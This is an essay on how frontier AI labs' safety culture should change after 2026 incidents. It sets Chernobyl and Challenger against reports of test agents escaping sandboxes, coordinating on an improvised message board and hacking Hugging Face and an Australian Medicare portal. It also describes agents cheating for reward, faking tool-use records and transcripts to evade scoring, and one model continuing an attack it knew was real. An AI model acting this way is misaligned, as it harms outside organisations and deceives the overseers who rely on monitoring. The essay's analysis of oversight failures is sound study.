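# Changing safety culture at a frontier AI lab after a major failure

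## What safety culture is and why a technical fix may leave it unchanged

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety competes with its other goals. The phrase comes from nuclear power, and accident investigators in other industries have since adopted it. An organisation whose reactor, rocket or software has done serious harm can usually find the faulty part and repair it. It is harder to decide what else has to change, which might be who can stop work, what people are promoted for, whether bad news reaches senior managers, or who checks from outside.

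Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face that question. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Some of a lab's safety staff research how to make models behave as their developers intend, some test new models for dangerous abilities, and some build the filters and monitors that surround a model once customers have it. The safety team consists of the people who assess a model's dangers and either advise on safeguards or decide on them, and it matters a good deal which they do.

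Much of their work is done through a safety framework, the lab's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out the if-then logic that such a policy needs. If a model passes a threshold on some measure of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, its safeguards must pass a matching threshold, so that the overall risk stays below a level the lab has set in advance. In early 2025 they found no developer that had explicitly set that level. They point out that such a lab still has a limit, but it is implicit in the safeguards the lab chooses and hard for outsiders to identify.

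### A term from Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but left its meaning open. Over the next five years, its use grew in the industry without agreement on what it covered. In *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), the group defined it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that questions of plant safety receive, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". The group meant this definition to cover structure as well as attitudes. It expected managers to provide clear lines of authority, enough resources, audits, and sensible rewards and sanctions. It also expected staff to be alert and use judgement, since following good procedures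 mechanically is not enough.

The weak point of this definition is its last word, "significance". *Taming Prometheus* (Susan Silbey, 2009) quotes Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants and called working out that significance in a particular case "the crux of the quandary". Hardly anyone in an organisation heading for an accident thinks they are giving a danger too little attention.

Safety climate is a narrower idea than safety culture. It is what staff say, at a given moment, about how much safety counts where they work. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, and Silbey complains that much of the literature treats the result as if it were the culture. But climate can improve while the culture stays the same. In the month after an accident, nearly everyone may sincerely say that safety comes first while a manager keeps signing the same exceptions as before.

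### What a lab does, says and takes for granted

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein divided culture into three levels: visible practices (which he called "artifacts"), stated values, and the underlying assumptions that people no longer notice they hold.

A lab might have a rule that nobody may start testing an AI agent until a security engineer has checked whether the agent can reach the open internet. The visible practice is the check, with its form and signature. The stated value, found in the lab's safety framework and the chief executive's speeches, is that containment comes before speed. The underlying assumption is that the test will start on the planned day. When the engineer finds and records a gap, a manager marks it "to fix" and the test starts anyway. Nobody has lied or broken a rule, and the staff would sincerely deny that it is company policy for the test always to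 start.

*Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, quotes Schein's advice to look for places where practice conflicts with stated values and then find out what is driving the practice. In the imagined lab, those places are the forms that were signed with gaps still open. Suppose an agent escapes through one of the gaps, and the lab closes it and requires a second engineer to check the form. Both steps are sensible, but if the test still has to start on the planned day, both engineers are under the same pressure to sign with gaps open.

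### How O-ring damage became acceptable

People who are trying to be careful can still form an assumption like that. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which repeated departures from a standard come to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. Her case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

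The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, originally expected no hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed what happened to that standard.

In a pressure test in 1977, the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other instead of together, which loosened the seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not think the test proved a serious problem, and the design was not changed. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of the rings by 0.053 inches, and nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, Marshall conceded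 that engineers could not count on the second ring as a backup, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and its crew. NASA's rules required flight systems to survive a single failure, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

Two more rings came back damaged in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone. NASA relied on that margin of about five per cent to approve the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" even though the design had allowed for none.

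The allowance did not hold for long. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch to that date, and gas got past a primary ring and heated the one behind it. Thiokol concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". In June, Thiokol took apart a booster from an April flight and found that one primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly double the supposed maximum, and had probably never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal bar on flying until someone resolves the problem or justifies the risk. He then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

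The night before Challenger launched with a joint temperature of 31°F, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

In a 1996 book on the accident, Vaughan broke each round of this history into the same steps. A sign of danger appears, and officials formally acknowledge it. Engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. Its safe return then becomes part of the evidence for the next round. The standard shifted each time because reviewers compared the new damage with the damage that the last review had accepted, even though the original design allowed for none.

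Vaughan argues that the signals did not look like warnings to people inside NASA. Some were mixed, with a bad flight followed by a clean one. Some were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur, as with the record cold of January 1985. Others came so often that they seemed normal. People higher up received more conclusions than data, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Thiokol told Marshall in early February 1985 that low temperature made gas leaks past the ring more likely. The top-level review two weeks later included only one reference to erosion, which was described as "acceptable", and did not mention cold.

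One weakness of this account is that some people did object. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned a vice president in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and that October a colleague, Robert Ebeling, began a progress report with the word "HELP!". So some months before the launch, not everyone still believed that the rings were safe enough. Ebeling had come to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors. When the Presidential Commission asked whether he had told anyone, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people". Normalisation explains the gradual acceptance of risk from 1977 better than it explains the last half-year, when rank and schedule seem to have mattered at least as much.

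### Correcting an error and questioning a rule

The organisational theorist Chris Argyris distinguished two ways of responding to errors. In single-loop learning, people detect and correct an error but keep the goals and rules under which it arose. In double-loop learning, they also question those goals and rules. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which corrects the temperature of a room but cannot question the setting.

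After Challenger, NASA had to redesign the joint, which was a single-loop fix. A double-loop question would have been why the manager responsible for having the boosters ready to fly could also waive the restriction on flying them. In the imagined lab, the single-loop fix is to close the gap, and the double-loop question is why a failed check has never changed a test date.

NASA changed much more than the joint. Vaughan records that it moved out the managers responsible, began tracking all anomalies over time, let engineers into every level of the pre-flight reviews and created a safety office at headquarters. But that office never got the direct authority the investigators had called for, and safety staff at the individual space centres were still funded by the activities they oversaw. The changes also did not address budget pressure from Congress and the White House. In 2003 NASA lost a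 second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting strikes by loose foam much as it had once accepted erosion. Vaughan acknowledges that nobody can say how much of the relapse was ordinary forgetting, so the case does not isolate one cause. It does show that an organisation can change many procedures without changing the arrangement that determines how people use them.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) The paper holds that safety is a property of the whole system of people, incentives and software, and that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. Good test results and added filters are therefore necessary but not enough to establish safety. The paper also lists conditions that have preceded disasters elsewhere, including "no bad news" cultures, constant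 rush and weak internal controls, and argues that they are widespread in information technology. The list comes from published accounts of past disasters, so it is a reason to look for these conditions at a frontier lab, but it does not prove that any particular lab has them.

A technical fix is a change to software, tests, monitoring or infrastructure that leaves authority, rewards and habits as they were. It may be all that is needed if the failure came from an ordinary bug that nobody had reason to suspect. But if staff already knew about the gap, then someone decided to accept it, and the fix does not address that decision.

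### Whether "culture" explains anything

Explaining accidents by culture is suspiciously easy because the reasoning can be circular. Investigators infer from an accident that a company's safety culture was poor, then give the poor culture as the cause of the accident. Silbey found more than 2,250 articles that mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before, and objects that these articles tend to invoke culture "as both the explanation and remedy" for disaster. Since people mostly recognise safety by the absence of accidents, a safety culture becomes "observable only when it ceases to exist".

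Silbey's larger complaint is that talk of a shared culture hides the different interests of managers and workers and their very unequal power to pursue them. She also argues that it tends to shift responsibility onto the staff with the least authority. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014) worry about rigour, because researchers who narrow "culture" to "safety culture" risk losing what made the anthropologists' concept useful for analysis.

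Silbey gives an example in which the label "safety culture" was misleading. After the 1984 explosion at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, and inspectors cited hundreds of longstanding violations there. The spokesman's explanation was wrong, but it was specific enough to be tested against events, as explanations that cite safety culture should be.

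"Culture" is worth using as an explanation only when it refers to decisions that someone could have observed before the accident. In 1991 the IAEA's nuclear safety advisers wrote that attitudes are intangible, so anyone judging them must work from their tangible results. They also predicted that every organisation, on reading a description of good safety culture, would reply "But this is what we do already". Challenger meets the standard because Mulloy's waivers of the launch constraint had dates and signatures, and anyone reading the files in the autumn of 1985 could have counted them and noticed that the constraint had not stopped a single launch. The equivalents at a frontier lab would be how often a safety finding has delayed a release, who signed the exceptions to the safety framework, and what happened to the people who objected. Mulloy's waivers stand out partly because everyone knows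 the shuttle was lost, and the remedy for that hindsight is to choose beforehand what to count.

People who agree that a lab must change after a serious failure still disagree about where to begin. The narrowest view is that better tests, tighter containment and closer monitoring are enough, and that a wider overhaul would mostly be a distraction. Others would make the safety team independent and, above all, give it stop authority, the power to halt a training run, test or release without first persuading those who want it to go ahead. A third group would begin with pay, promotion and deadlines, because they expect staff to do what earns them credit, whatever the written policy. Some put protection for people who report problems first, since managers cannot act on a danger that their staff are afraid to mention. Still others doubt that a company in a commercial race will keep up any of this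 for long unless regulators, auditors, courts or customers force it to.

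## The 2026 agent incidents and the warnings that were missed

The Hugging Face incident is a good test of these views because people inside OpenAI had seen parts of the problem about six weeks before the attack. In July 2026 the company was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off certain safeguards so the scores would reflect the models' full abilities. Hundreds of agents escaped their isolated test environment, coordinated through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to score better on the test.

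Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI staff's decisions comes from a technical report the company published in August. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, also investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) puts their count at about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. But OpenAI limited their investigation to a period that began no earlier than 26 June, so they could not confirm the company's account of the first warning.

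### Three warnings before the attack

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they should have had no access. Agents had started the board two weeks earlier, during training and well before the July test. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom the team told, if anyone, or whether anyone considered stopping the training. OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains only that the wider implications "were not yet understood".

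Missing the warning caused delay and may also have affected the behaviour of the model that led the attack. That model trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later found that agents had probed off-limits systems more and more often during one of the training runs behind that model, and that training had reinforced the behaviour.

The second warning reached people whose job was to respond to it. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal software service both as a message board and as a route to other systems. They had identified the test and the service involved two weeks before the attack, but the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

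OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, and does not say who received it or who made the final decision. One possible reason is that agents taking a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so an attack on the wrong target may have looked like a minor fault in the test. That would fit Vaughan's observation that signals which look like warnings afterwards can look ordinary at the time. It is hard to tell whether the decision was careless, or reasonable but unlucky, without knowing how many similar alerts the same staff had handled that came to nothing.

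Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out the same service. The next day responders opened a security incident and found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. On 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were on the internet again.

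According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know that the message board existed or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had found it only eight days earlier. OpenAI does not explain why neither finding reached those leaders, or who approved the restart. Staff treated the incident as a damaged service with a security hole and fixed both, which Argyris would call single-loop learning. Leaders who did not know what the agents had been using the service for had little reason to ask whether the test should continue.

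### How OpenAI found out

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI staff contacted the company as customers to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. They did not yet know that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, published by iTnews, cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that by the time OpenAI noticed, the threat was long over and the FBI already knew of it.

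On 19 July a monitoring tool raised another alert, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed the match. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. In the meantime the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

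On both 27 June and 19 July, a tool raised an alert and responders traced it to ExploitGym. On 19 July they stopped the test before linking it to any victim outside the company, so staff could evidently halt a test on internal evidence alone. OpenAI does not say why the responses differed. The agents had got further into its systems by 19 July, and the news from Hugging Face was three days old, which may have made everyone more alert.

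OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts more weight on inadequate monitoring, which failed to alert the researchers running the test. Inadequate monitoring explains the week after the attack well, but it does not explain why the test continued on 27 June, when the monitoring worked.

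### The Australian breach

While reviewing billions of past runs, OpenAI found that another agent had broken into an Australian government system before the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June the agent, which was researching medical spending, got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August.

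The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, using an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Agency staff did not open the message until the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, so the government caused part of the delay.

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) puts OpenAI's delay at 84 days, though the Australian dates make it 83. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI's staff recorded the breach, and better monitoring might have shortened that period. At least 29 more passed before OpenAI notified Australia. In the middle of those 29 days, on 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face, which included a plan to settle who decides about notifying affected parties.

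Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reported that the company conceded it had bungled its response.

Accounts of what the agent had done also differed somewhat. Albanese said it had written files to an internal server, and Novaknown noted that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. But OpenAI had already told Services Australia in an email on 10 September that the model created a small test file on the server and read it back. Both sides say there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

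### What the reviews turned up elsewhere

The Australian case was one of many under review. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. In episodes that were already public, OpenAI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and tried to hack US government websites.

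The total comes from unnamed sources and is easy to misread. It includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave, and most of the episodes caused no known harm. The labs also run at least hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate produces a large count. Still, if the figure is roughly right, someone at each lab has to decide which of many episodes should stop work, as the on-call staff had to on 27 June.

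OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment, had left the access open, and neither company had noticed. Most of the time the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One older model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while the newest of the three models stopped.

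Anthropic at first judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to one of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both and listed two faults in the models, a habit of explaining away evidence that a target was real and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The same post acknowledges a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. In that case Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

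Meta's disclosure came on 5 August and also involved Irregular. Meta attributed the internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The news site The Information reported the breach the same day. It said the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had made changes inside the other company's systems, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026). Anthropic, which had a similar error with the same contractor, wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

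The Moonshot case became public on 6 August, when the American firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, the Chinese company's flagship model, had escaped a test environment developed by the UK institute, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over how much to blame the model's guardrails and how much to blame the environment's configuration. Kimi K3 is openly available to developers, so others can test it without Moonshot's involvement. The case therefore reveals little about how Moonshot handles bad news.

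| Incident | Breach | Company recognised it | Told those affected | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one not yet reached) | 30 July |
| Meta, one company | Not known | Not known | Not known | 5 August |
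| Moonshot, test environment | Not known | Not known | Not known | 6 August, through Frontier Security |

Anthropic was by far the slowest to notice, since its earliest breach went undetected for nearly three months at least. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack nine days after it began and was the quickest to tell the victim. But Hugging Face had already detected and announced the attack, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the matter quiet.

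A company's willingness to pass on bad news is easier to judge when the victim has noticed nothing. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected its models, and Anthropic contacted them three days after identifying the breaches. OpenAI took at least 29 days to contact Australia. It had far more runs to sort through, which may explain some of the difference, but it had found the run involving Australia by 12 August.

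### Pauses and resumptions

The labs did stop work several times in 2026, for periods ranging from two days to several weeks:

- April: Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, after it found that some of them rewarded cheating.
- 5–7 July: OpenAI took the compromised service offline, then resumed its hacking tests two days later.
- 19–25 July: OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, shut down work on the family of unreleased models, and then ended all training and use of the model that had led the attack.
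- 23 July: Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- 26 August: OpenAI disclosed that it had delayed training runs for its frontier models.
- 31 August: Anthropic announced that its hacking tests and most of its training had resumed under new controls, with some high-risk environments still paused.
- Late September: OpenAI paused training on its most capable models. As of early December, it is unclear when that pause ended.

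OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the September pause would end "only when we are confident" that additional safeguards and alignment improvements were in place. This commitment is weaker than the if-then rules Campos and colleagues describe, because outsiders cannot check confidence against a threshold. The pause in early July shows the risk of relying on confidence. The staff who restarted the tests on 7 July presumably thought they had fixed the problem, but they had fixed only the part they knew about.

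### Sorting the causes

The technical causes are the best documented. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, had focused on staff using models to write code rather than on research runs. ExploitGym also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A lab can fix all of these problems without changing who is in charge. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

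Unclear authority to act on alerts may also have contributed. In its August plan, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing work, isolating systems, notifying victims and approving a restart, which suggests that those rights were unclear in July. OpenAI also now expects on-call staff to pause work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. On 27 June, the default was to continue the test unless someone made the case for stopping it. However, OpenAI has not said whether the on-call staff lacked the authority to stop the test or saw no need to, and the two call for different remedies.

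There is little evidence about what staff gain or lose by stopping work. OpenAI has examined in detail how training rewarded its models, but it is unclear what the responders of 27 June stood to lose by halting a test. The evidence from Anthropic is more relevant. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. The reviewers may have felt pressure to keep up, or the detector may just have raised too many false alarms. Anthropic seems to allow for both explanations, since it plans stricter rules for dismissing warnings as well as more precise detection.

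In the spring, Anthropic put security, reliability and privacy ahead of speed. It moved about 150 product engineers to that work, paused most new product features and set strict conditions for each team's return. But the effort overlooked the tests that outside contractors ran, where the breaches were already happening.

Communication failures are easier to establish. At OpenAI, one team knew about the message board in May and responders knew in June, but the leaders handling the July incident did not. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left a test environment open to the internet, and neither company knew. The Australian delay was also a communication failure, at least from 12 August, unless someone senior at OpenAI knew and chose to wait. In that case, it was a decision about disclosure that clearer reporting lines would not have prevented.

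Outside oversight played little part until something had already gone wrong. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, Anthropic checked its records because OpenAI had disclosed the incident, and OpenAI chose its own investigators. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that even Europe's legal reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack.

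## The case for better testing and monitoring without a wider overhaul

OpenAI's leaders take the narrowest view of what went wrong. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, who oversees the teams whose models escaped, told MIT Technology Review in September that the hacks were accidents during the testing of experimental models. According to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of the interview, Chen traced the known escapes to one cluster of activity in May and June, when the same few models ran under the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI has since dropped.

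According to *OpenAI Defends Safety Record Amid Hack Fallout as Trump Touts AI Self-Regulation* (2026), Chen also rejected the idea that a company with visible effects on the world must be training unsafe models. This objection has some merit, because OpenAI is searching its records back to January and each breach it finds makes news, while a lab that never looked would have none to announce.

The best evidence for the narrow view comes from an experiment that OpenAI ran after the attack. Customers use a model through a harness, the software that controls what the model can do, and under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. The July tests ran without the harness and system prompt that protect ChatGPT. OpenAI measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that adding them could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The company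 got that result without changing its managers or habits. But OpenAI designed the measurement after it knew what to look for, and the next failure may take another form.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, gave Scientific American a similarly undramatic interpretation. He said the agent did what the testers had asked. "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically," he said.

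Supporters of this view can also point to Anthropic and Meta, whose models reached other companies' systems from test environments that involved the same contractor. If labs with different leaders and different reputations for caution fail in similar ways, weak isolation of test environments may explain more than any one lab's culture. The comparison makes it harder to blame something specific to OpenAI, but it is not decisive, because the labs are also all racing to release new models.

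### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced its changes in stages between August and November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. The company had concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. Training takes place offline, and work halts automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

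Some of the changes are purely technical, while others alter what staff do or what the company spends.

| Change | Announced | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation and offline training | August to November | Technology |
| Automatic halt when a model reaches the internet | November | Technology |
| Means of stopping a research model within 35 seconds | November | Technology |
| Compulsory monitoring of models' reasoning during tool-using training and tests, from GPT-5.6 Sol's level upwards | August | Technology and resources |
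| Shift of 5–10% of computing from training to safety work | September | Resources |
| Transfer of staff to security, safety and alignment | August | Resources |
| Expected pause if responders cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | August | Routine |
| Faster handoffs between research and security teams | September | Routine |
| Structured safety documentation before a frontier training run continues | September, as a proposal | Routine |

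The shift in computing power is more than a technical fix, because a lab cannot use the same computing power for both monitoring and building a better model. But Chen's figure of 5–10% is hard to judge without knowing how much safety work received before, and it includes the monitoring that OpenAI's new rules require.

The documentation proposal could change more. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that such documentation should be required to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. Staff would then have to justify continuing, which would reverse the default of 27 June. However, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the framework for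 them.

Automatic halts are another way to address concerns about culture. If software stops a run, no junior engineer has to find the courage to do it, and no manager can pressure the engineer not to. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such a halt might well have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, whatever the on-call staff advised. It would not have prevented the restart on 7 July, because people still decide when a stopped test may resume. They also decide how sensitive the alarm should be, and a team under pressure can make it less sensitive after repeated false alarms.

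### How new procedures could change beliefs

Defenders of the narrow view can accept that culture matters and argue that it will follow procedure. Schein thought that a group's underlying assumptions grow out of its experience of what has worked. If so, a lab can change the assumptions by changing the experience, and its everyday response to failed checks would matter more than speeches about safety.

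Staff at the imagined lab assume that a test will start on the planned day. Suppose the software now blocks any test while a gap is open. The first delay causes an argument. By the tenth, planners have begun to leave a spare week in the schedule, and engineers report gaps earlier because a late report disrupts everyone's work more. The staff no longer assume that a test will start regardless, although nobody has tried to change their beliefs.

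The normalisation of deviance before Challenger is evidence that practice can change a standard. In that case practice wore the standard down, but it can presumably build one up too.

But staff also learn from exceptions. If managers waive a new rule the first time it becomes expensive, staff learn that the rule is for show. So if the theory is right, the rules will sometimes stop work the company badly wants to do, and outsiders can partly check whether this happens.

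There is some evidence for this at OpenAI. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of danger. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might meet that threshold for hacking, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused training for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". If that is right, a rule the company wrote before the attack helped to stop work without any overhaul. Around the start of October, OpenAI also shelved an Astra launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

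Both decisions came while journalists and governments were watching closely. Stopping work at great expense will be harder when few outsiders are paying attention, as NASA's return to old habits before the loss of Columbia suggests.

### When trial and error is safe

OpenAI's general method is iterative deployment. A lab releases a model, watches how people use it, fixes the problems that appear, and applies the lessons to a more capable successor. OpenAI (2025) named this method as a foundation of its safety framework in an update before that year's AI summit in Paris. The reasoning is that nobody can foresee everything millions of users will do with a model, so a lab should make its mistakes while its models are still too weak to do much damage. A lab that waited for complete knowledge before releasing a very strong model would first learn from real use when mistakes could do the most damage.

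The method seems to have worked better for customers than for OpenAI's researchers, who ran its least understood models without some of the protections customers had. One could conclude that OpenAI should extend its existing method to internal use and doesn't need a new one.

Trial and error is safe when failures are small enough to survive, visible enough to notice, reversible, and informative enough to prevent the next one. The 2026 incidents meet these conditions unevenly.

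The harm was small in that nobody has reported a death or a lasting outage. Yet agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers, along with passwords and keys for its databases and messaging. The damage was limited largely because the agents' aim was narrow. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more harm, so the safeguards do not deserve credit for the limited damage.

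The labs were weakest at seeing what their agents were doing. Agents had been breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure for weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026), and Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for months. Wider monitoring would probably help, but METR found that agents had researched how to edit or delete the transcripts of their own work, and had successfully tested ways to fake the record of which tools they used. They did so because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Monitoring that relies on those transcripts is reliable only to the extent that the lab can stop agents from altering them.

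Some of the harm was reversible. OpenAI could cancel stolen credentials, rebuild servers and lock away the model that led the attack. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and nobody can reliably retract data once it is public.

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the July attack: cheating for reward, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. OpenAI could also have learned from the outage on 4 July, which did much less harm. But when staff rebuilt the damaged service, they cleared the agents' message board as a side effect, and agents had a new one by 8 July. An organisation learns little from a small failure if the people who see the evidence do not recognise it or pass it on, so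 the narrow view depends partly on the staff habits it proposes to leave unchanged.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had set its strongest models to attack its new containment. The findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. This is a better way to fail, because such an exercise can be designed so that a failure meets all four conditions. The main limit is that today's models may miss weaknesses that next year's will find.

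### Robinson's objection

In early October, David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety team, resigned and attacked this approach in an essay for The Atlantic. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

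The essay's main argument is about how often failures happen and how large they get, more than about character. In a passage that appears in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the scale of those failures "is growing as systems get more capable". A lab that relies on this method will eventually have a failure too large to learn from. Robinson wants layers of backup and slow planning, as in a nuclear plant, so that one human mistake cannot lead to disaster. Whether such practices suit AI labs is a separate question.

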